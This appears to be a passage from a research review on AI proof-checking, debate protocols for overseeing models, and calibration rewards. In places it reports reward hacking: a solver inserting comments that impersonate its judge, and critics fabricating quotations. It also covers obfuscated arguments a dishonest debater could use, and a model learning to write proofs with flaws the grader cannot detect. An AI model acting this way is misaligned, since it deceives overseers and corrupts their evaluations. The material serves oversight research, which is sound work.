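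Experiments confirm that repeated readings soon stop helping. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120b for up to 64 separate verdicts on each proof. They rejected a proof if enough verdicts were negative, setting the threshold to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. This method caught 35.6% of flawed research-level proofs with either 16 or 64 verdicts. For flawed competition proofs, the share caught fell slightly, from 41.4% with 16 verdicts to 39.7% with 64.

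Checkers built on different companies' models may not make independent errors. A flawed proof of First Proof's problem 7 passed the final review of Google's agent Aletheia. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested the same proof on three simple checkers built on OpenAI models, and all three repeatedly accepted it.

In a more extreme case, a method developed by Nie and colleagues found a mistake in a draft paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Human readers and twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. If each round had an independent 40% chance of missing a flaw, all twelve would miss it about one time in 60,000. This is a single case that the researchers chose to report, but it suggests that the rounds were far from independent.

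### Proposing errors, then testing them

Nie and colleagues designed their method, OSVerify, to do better than repeated verdicts. It rests on the idea that testing a specific objection is easier than finding one. The method has four steps:

1. A model splits the proof in two, then splits each part again, unless a part is too simple to divide.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists specific errors that might invalidate the proof. It can see the full text throughout.
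3. The model examines each proposed error 16 times and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial.
4. The proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any one error received. If the score reaches a threshold, the method rejects the proof.

The table gives false acceptance rates at a threshold chosen to keep false rejections at or below 5%. Putnam and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and the last set consists of attempts at First Proof's research problems.

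| Proofs | Model | False acceptances, 16 verdicts on the whole proof | False acceptances, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 30% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 42% | 17% |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 15% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 17% | 14% |
| First Proof | gpt-oss-120b | 64% | 42% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 40% |

The checker in the worked example, which accepted 95% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones, is realistic because it matches OSVerify with GPT-5 mini on research problems. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models to simulate checking proofs beyond the checker's ability, so stronger models should have lower error rates on the same proofs.

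Part of the improvement on the Putnam set may come from checkers recognising writing style, because the correct proofs there are official solutions and models wrote the flawed ones. Models wrote all the Hard2Verify proofs, which removes this clue. On that set, OSVerify reduced GPT-5 mini's false acceptances by only 3 points but halved those of gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers also chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they scored it, which a user can't do. In a fairer test with gpt-oss-120b, they set the threshold using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 correct proofs (4%) and accepted 13 of 58 flawed ones (22%). If 20% of the proofs submitted to this checker were correct, 52% of those it accepted would be correct. The threshold for repeated verdicts was so lenient that the method accepted all 108 proofs, so its acceptance of a proof was no evidence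 that the proof was correct.

Measured error rates also depend on the experts' labels. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 proofs labelled correct were flawed, which another expert confirmed. One was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof claimed that every interior cut must run right across the large rectangle. A wide rectangle above two narrow ones is a counterexample, because the cut between the narrow ones stops at the wide one. Under the original labels, a checker that rejected the proof for this error would have been counted as wrong.

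The checker's strictness is a separate choice. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision, so a checker that allows repairs might reasonably accept all 11.

### Checking a proof in pieces

Sun's method makes the model expand each step of the proof instead of looking for errors directly. An agent divides the text into single deductions, marks each one as open, and then writes out the reasoning behind it in more detail. The agent has to separate what comes from the proof, what comes from outside results, and what is routine background. Every outside result needs its own proof or a precise source.

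The agent marks a step as verified only if the step has all of this support. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then check again to confirm the flaw. It accepts the proof if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five consecutive rounds.

Sun tested the method on 21 attempts at First Proof's first batch of problems, of which 11 were correct and 10 flawed. The table shows averages over three runs.

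| Checker | Flawed proofs accepted, of 10 | Correct proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Strict step-level agent | 0 | 3 |

The agent accepted none of the ten flawed proofs, but overall it was no more accurate than the same model reading sentence by sentence. Both judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly, with the agent making one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection. That tradeoff is good if a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection, but ten flawed proofs are too few to establish that the difference is real. The 95% interval for the agent's false acceptance rate runs from 0% to 31%. At 31%, with a 20% base rate of correct proofs, an accepted proof would be correct only 37% of the time, the same as in the worked example.

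The three false rejections all involved conventions that experts leave unstated. Two proofs of problem 10 divided by a matrix's diagonal entries, which the stated definition allows to be zero. Experts assume that these entries are positive for this kind of matrix. The agent misjudged whether experts would accept the proofs, but it was right that the proofs relied on an unstated assumption. A user could resolve such an objection by asking a specialist one question.

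Contamination may also have affected the results, because the First Proof problems and much discussion of them are public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed contact with that material. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct verdict on all 21 proofs when asked only to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen First Proof material in training, but it may simply be a better checker with that prompt.

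Barkallah and colleagues also split proofs into pieces, but their method rewrites the proof before checking it. In pseudo-formalization, a model turns the proof into a hierarchy of short modules in ordinary language, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument connecting them. The instructions forbid the model to add reasoning or repair mistakes, and a further check compares the modules with the original. The model then verifies each module separately, assuming that the results it cites from other modules are correct. Finally, the model reviews the objections and decides which ones count.

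FirstProofGradingBench tests the method on research mathematics, using the solutions and referee reports from First Proof's second batch. It excludes one system whose proofs had many errors and includes only solutions on which the referees agreed. It contains 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 distinct errors. For this test, GPT-5.5 could also search the web to check definitions and the exact conditions of cited theorems.

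| Method, one run | Referees' errors found | Objections that matched a referee's error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

Repeated runs raised the share of errors found by pseudo-formalization to 71%, but hardly changed the result for whole proofs.

These are rates per error, so they don't give the false acceptance rate for proofs. A checker can miss one of a proof's two errors and still reject the proof. The benchmark has only three correct proofs, so it can't measure false rejections well either. Even if a checker accepted all three, the 95% interval for its false rejection rate would run from 0% to 71%. Some of the unmatched objections may also identify real errors that the referees missed, as the relabelled proofs in Hard2Verify suggest.

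Splitting a proof into modules also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound modules, independently, it will object to 10% of correct proofs with ten modules and 87% of those with 200. It would therefore falsely reject longer proofs more often, even if it were equally good at spotting a flaw in any one module.

The method therefore needs its final review of objections. When Barkallah and colleagues removed it in a test on Hard2Verify, the method did worse than asking a model to judge the whole proof. Splitting the proof without rewriting it did not help either. When the model judged each step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, it used about 56 calls per proof and found only as many errors as when it judged all the steps in one call.

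### Grades instead of verdicts

A grader who gives partial credit must find errors and judge how serious they are. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested language models on this task using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and planted errors designed to lose particular points under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems. Two experts, and then language models, graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7.

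The researchers measured how closely the models agreed with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more heavily. Agreement among the experts was 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, as is usual for a new research proof, the best model scored 0.53.

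The models gave grades rather than verdicts, so they have no false acceptance or rejection rates. The closest equivalents are grades that are too high or too low. Three of the four models in the table were much too generous when the researchers took the most common of 16 grades. The table also includes MABGrader, a method in which the model writes a defence of each possible grade and then repeatedly scores how fair the defences are, spending more effort on the promising ones.

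| Model | Agreement, most common grade | Agreement, MABGrader | Mean error in points, most common grade | Mean error in points, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |

A grader's mean error can be near zero even when it makes large errors in both directions. With MABGrader, Kimi's grades were only 0.2 points too high on average, but their typical (root mean square) error was 2.65 points out of 7. MABGrader also needs a reference solution, so it can't grade the first proof of a theorem.

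### Are longer proofs harder to check?

The evidence on longer texts is discouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected specific errors, 109 in total. GPT-5.4 mini read each paper eight times, either whole or in modules, and missed roughly 40% of the errors with both methods. The same model missed only about 10% of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify's competition proofs, which are much shorter.

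The papers are longer and contain harder mathematics. Their errors are also unusually hard to spot, since the papers' authors missed them before posting. The harder mathematics or the subtler errors could explain the lower detection rate even if length had no effect.

One comparison is weak evidence that length matters. The two methods found similar shares of the errors in competition proofs, but pseudo-formalization found more of the errors in the papers. Models may be less attentive when a text is long, in which case smaller pieces would help. If each module has at most L characters and the hierarchy is at most D levels deep, the text needed for one check is at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), regardless of the proof's total length. But the rewriting may help with difficult mathematics for other reasons, such as making hidden assumptions explicit.

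A better way to study length is to use proofs whose steps are all easy. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that comes close to this. Its proofs use a small logical language whose rules fit in a prompt, so they require no mathematical knowledge, and a program determines which proofs are correct. In the basic checking task, a model judges 300 proofs, half of them flawed, and must identify the first error in each flawed one, so it gets no credit for rejecting a proof for the wrong reason.

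But these proofs are short. They average 31 steps, 90% have fewer than 50, and the longest has 125. Success on them would not show that a model can check a 40-page argument, where one step may cite a definition from 30 pages earlier. Testing models on concise and padded versions of the same proof, with and without a planted flaw, would show whether length changes how often they miss flaws or reject correct proofs.

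### Confidence in one's own answers

The easiest checker to use is the model that wrote the proof, but models tend to favour their own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether authorship alone changes a model's confidence. They showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four possible answers, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version of the conversation and came from the user in the other.

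The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "high" or "very high". The effect varied greatly between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced the expected calibration error, by 18 points on average when confidence was stated as a percentage. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Lower estimates alone could therefore explain the improvement, as with the bug-hunting prompt for code. The questions were also far simpler than proofs.

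The evidence that models favour their own proofs is mixed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared how two models judged flawed proofs in the logical language. OpenAI's o3 accepted its own flawed proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.066). Gemini accepted its own flawed proofs 10 points less often than o3's, which could also be chance.

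Removing the sense of authorship doesn't cure overconfidence either, since the reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro study were far too confident about patches they had not written. Having the model check steps in isolation may help more. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing inferences that they reject when shown them alone. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors by checking individual steps without the surrounding proof, although it will still miss those it also gets wrong in isolation.

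## Debate over arguments too long to judge whole

Checking an argument step by step still takes one check per step, which is impractical when the argument is very long. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method that can work with a single check. One model defends the argument, a rival challenges part of it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, rules on whatever is still in dispute at the end. They intended debate as a way to train models by rewarding the winner, and hoped that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones.

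### Following one branch

Suppose a model claims that its change to a billing system charges every customer the right amount.

1. The defender splits the claim in two: the new function computes the right total, and every other file passes it the right data. The challenger disputes the first part.
2. The defender splits that part again: the function adds up the items correctly, and it rounds the tax correctly. The challenger disputes the rounding.
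3. The defender says that the function calls a library's rounding routine, and that this routine rounds half a cent up. The challenger disputes the second statement.
4. The judge looks up the library version in use and finds that it rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent. The defender loses.

A full tree of this depth has eight statements at the bottom, and the judge examined one. With ten rounds, the judge would examine one of 1,024. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formalizes this saving in terms of the minimum number of bits a judge must read for the honest side to always win.

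The saving depends on the challenger knowing which branch contains the error. The original theory guaranteed this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. For example, the debater might claim that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, has no prime factors. The debater picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. A primality test shows that one of these statements must be false, but a challenger who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

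The same trick works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each the same way, using new statements, and exactly one of the four is false. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 statements is false. Each is 99.9% likely to be true, yet F is certainly false. A judge can hardly distinguish this from a sound argument of the same size, because a random check of 100 statements would miss the false one 90% of the time.

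Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem in debates between people about physics. They believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, although they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Honest arguments were also long and fragile, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw, either because they are small or because they stay correct unless many of their parts fail.

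Barnes and Christiano also required debaters to state probabilities, and rewarding wins would have encouraged overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98% of debates a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. They therefore used a scoring rule that gives debaters the best average score for stating the true probability.

### Prover-estimator debate

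Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed the need to find the error. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives it a probability. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
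2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out whether the claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimate in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
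5. The prover picks a subclaim to contest, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round, the judge settles the contested claim directly.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that would all have to be true, but one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the claim a 0% chance of being true. It then assigns each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, on the basis that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be false. Every random draw therefore contains one false subclaim, which is consistent with the 0%. If the estimator had treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would have been true in 35% of draws, and the prover could have gained from the inconsistency.

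The prover can now contest any subclaim by saying that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so its average gain is zero. The estimator never found the error, but its probabilities were calibrated as far as the prover could tell, so the prover could not expect to gain by contesting them.

### The stability condition

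An estimator could defeat an honest prover's sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part. The protocol therefore guarantees the honest prover a reward only if its argument is stable. A split of the main claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's truth value changes with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however these changes are correlated.

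Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. The table gives ρ for two versions of this claim and for two proofs.

| Argument | Doubt about each supporting subclaim that is enough to deny the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | 26% | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 2% | 50 |
| Proof that needs all of its 10 steps | 10% | 10 |
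| Proof that needs all of its 200 steps | 0.5% | 200 |

If 66 studies favour a conclusion, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if only 50 favour it, one error is enough. In the second case, an estimator can assign each of the 50 studies only a 2% chance of being wrong and still give the true conclusion a probability of zero, if it assumes that exactly one of them is wrong.

The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round to catch such an estimator. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0%. If the argument is 4-stable, the estimator can make its answers look consistent only by being at least 25 points wrong about some subclaim. The honest prover contests that subclaim at four times the stakes and recovers the whole loss from the previous round. If the argument rests on 50 of 99 studies, the error on each subclaim is only 2 points, so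 contesting one at four times the stakes recovers only 8% of the loss.

Setting ρ to 50 would restore the balance, but the reward for a correct answer is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, the reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and about 1/6,000,000 when ρ is 50, which would be almost useless for training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

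P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that can be made as small as desired at the price of more computation. This second part doesn't need stability. An unstable argument can cost an honest prover its reward, but it can't make wrong answers pay.

A corollary covers the equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that the prover can complete, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions, where ε is a chosen error level.

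The prover needs only enough computation to answer its own subclaims. The estimator's requirement grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question in bits. Each unit can include a run of the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two sides' effort comparable, which is true only when q is very small. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. For 99 studies, it has 92 digits. The margin η also has to be much smaller than the reward. With ρ at 4, three rounds and ε at 1%, dividing by η² multiplies the requirement by another 655 million. These are upper limits, and a cleverer estimator might need far less.

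*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the explosion in q. In its protocol, the prover says which subclaims are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or contests a randomly chosen subclaim. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 statements are false, so a random pick finds one at least about 26% of the time. Over three rounds with ρ at 4, the chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check is at least 1 in 64. About 290 debates would therefore expose the false claim with 99% probability.

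Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol whatever the other side does, and this guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses the judge only as a source of answers can do much better, because any such protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries. For a proof with ten essential parts at each of three levels, that is about 1,000 queries, as many as the proof has steps.

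### Whether real arguments are stable

Barnes raised this objection when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the work to other researchers. Barnes read the condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step, and thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. Barnes granted that the honest debaters in those experiments might have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

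Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is in practice, and said that experiments with people and datasets of obfuscated arguments were needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, the prover could supply enough tests that no single one is decisive. A user with a 40-page informal proof gains little from the protocol unless much of the proof is redundant.

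Redundancy can make an argument stable if the pieces of evidence are independent. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly assuming it would undermine safety as well as usefulness.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. A much stronger prover could mislead the estimator in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

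### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training has to find such an estimator another way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accepts that training can reach only an approximate equilibrium.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the prover and the estimator. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger models settled the final subclaims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates to lower its Brier score, and the prover after every fifth batch through reinforcement learning.

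Neither improved reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the question and the estimates stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the models couldn't split claims coherently and so never played the game as intended. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't test obfuscated arguments. The failure shows that rewarding calibration isn't enough when the subclaims are incoherent and their labels unreliable.

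Brown-Cohen and colleagues had recommended updating the estimator several times for each prover update, as Guan and Hou did. They also argue that failure would be visible, because the prover's average payoff would fall below a known threshold. The theory of learning is at an early stage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds very little earlier work on it, and the closest examples assume fixed payoffs.

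### Experiments with simpler debates

Most experiments test a single exchange of arguments rather than repeated splitting. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They compared training in which the judge saw only the solution with training in which it also saw a critique by a second copy of the model. The second copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

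| Training signal | Peak accuracy of solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic's effect on the judge matters more here than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training continued. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and late in training it did so in nearly every solution. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

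But the critics also learned to manipulate the judge. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In a summary with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. A critic trained this way can expose errors, but its objections are not calibrated evidence that a claim is false.

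Without training, debate's results depend on the judge's ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. Judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, judging Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro.

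Debate may help human judges even where it doesn't help weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is no evidence that the benefit carries over (p = 1.0).

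## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator trained to give calibrated probabilities, but the usual training of reasoning models works against calibration. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and each update makes the responses that earned more reward more likely. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more reward on average than "I don't know", and the confidence stated with an answer has no effect on the reward.

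Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model would get if it stated 100% confidence in every answer and was wrong 37% of the time. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

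### Why a Brier reward works

Suppose a grader will label a claim correct with probability s, and the model states a confidence of c. Under a Brier penalty, the model loses (1 − c)² if the label is "correct" and c² if it is not. The average loss is

s(1 − c)² + (1 − s)c² = (c − s)² + s(1 − s).

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the model minimises its average penalty by stating c = s. If s is 30%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. Penalising the absolute difference between the confidence and the label is not proper. For the same claim, the average penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 0, so the model would learn to state 0%.

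The Brier penalty has a loophole if it is the whole reward. The remaining loss, s(1 − s), is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

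z − (c − z)².

A model whose stated confidence c equals its chance s of being right earns s − s(1 − s) = s² on average, so it gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can reward a model for giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn zero. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper rule can work if correctness has enough weight.

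*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from the question of when a model should abstain. A user sets a threshold t and wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward is z − (c − z)². Training on this average therefore prepares a model for users with different tolerances for error.

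Wu and colleagues tried a more direct method, telling the model the threshold in the prompt and penalising wrong answers accordingly, but it failed. The model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would see questions it couldn't reliably answer. After reasoning, the model gave an answer, discussed its uncertainty and stated its confidence in the answer.

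| Test | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The higher AUROC shows that the model's confidence became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, rather than just falling. The gain is still modest, because stating 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a similar mixture after calibration training. Most errors moved to low confidence, but confidence in correct answers also fell.

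The calibration reward mattered more than the discussion of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model, which was trained with that reward, skip the discussion, its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. The model rewarded only for correctness still had an error of 0.34 when they asked it to discuss its uncertainty.

RLCR's results were weaker in mathematics. A model trained with it on 15,000 problems had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.26 and 0.47 for a model trained on correctness alone. But a separate model trained only to predict which answers were right reached an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR matched that when the model was first trained on written examples of uncertainty analysis, but accuracy on other subjects was then lower (43.8% instead of 50.9%).

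On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also added up to more than 100%. Adding up confidences doesn't require knowing the right answer, so this test would expose some overconfidence about claims that nobody has checked.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives a reason why RLCR's gains are limited. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence numbers a model states, each in proportion to how often the model states it. Before training, the three models in the study stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand responses, training has little opportunity to reinforce that answer, even if it would often have been the better one.

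The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on the full range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, the researchers sample 50 responses and calculate the share that are correct. The target confidence for each response is the average of that share and the response's label, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 20% are correct, the target is 60% for a correct response and 10% for a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses for each target, training it to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

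| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR alone | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

All the training problems were mathematical. On other subjects, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but worsened AUROC, so the model had become less confident without getting better at recognising its errors. Adding RLCR improved both ECE and AUROC. The evidence on RLCR alone is more mixed than the table suggests. The paper's training curves show ECE falling with no rise in AUROC, whereas the averages over finished benchmarks show a clear rise.

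### What a lenient grader teaches

All these methods need a label for every response, but claims too expensive to check have none. The obvious substitute is the judgment of a fallible grader, such as another language model. The derivation above still applies, but s is now the probability that the grader accepts the claim.

Take the checker from the worked example on long proofs, which accepts 95% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones. If 20% of a model's proofs are correct and the model can't tell which, the grader accepts

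0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51.

The model maximises its reward by stating 51% confidence, the share of its claims that the grader accepts. That is 31 points higher than the share that are true, but its calibration would look perfect if measured with the same grader.

A model that does have information about a particular proof would distort it in the same way.

| True chance that the proof is correct | Confidence that earns the most reward |
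|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 100% | 95% |

The stated confidences keep the same order, so AUROC need not fall. A user who knew both of the grader's error rates could recover the true probability by subtracting 40 points from the stated confidence and dividing by 0.55, which turns 51% back into 20%.

This correction fails if the model can identify which flaws the grader misses. Suppose, as before, that the grader always accepts a third of flawed proofs because it can't detect their flaws, and accepts 10% of the other flawed proofs. A model that could distinguish all three kinds of proof would maximise its reward by stating 95% for a correct proof, 100% for a proof with an undetectable flaw and 10% for any other flawed proof. Its AUROC would be only 0.67, even though it could distinguish every correct proof from every flawed one. The RLCR reward would also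 favour writing proofs with undetectable flaws, which earn 1 on average, over correct proofs, which earn about 0.90.

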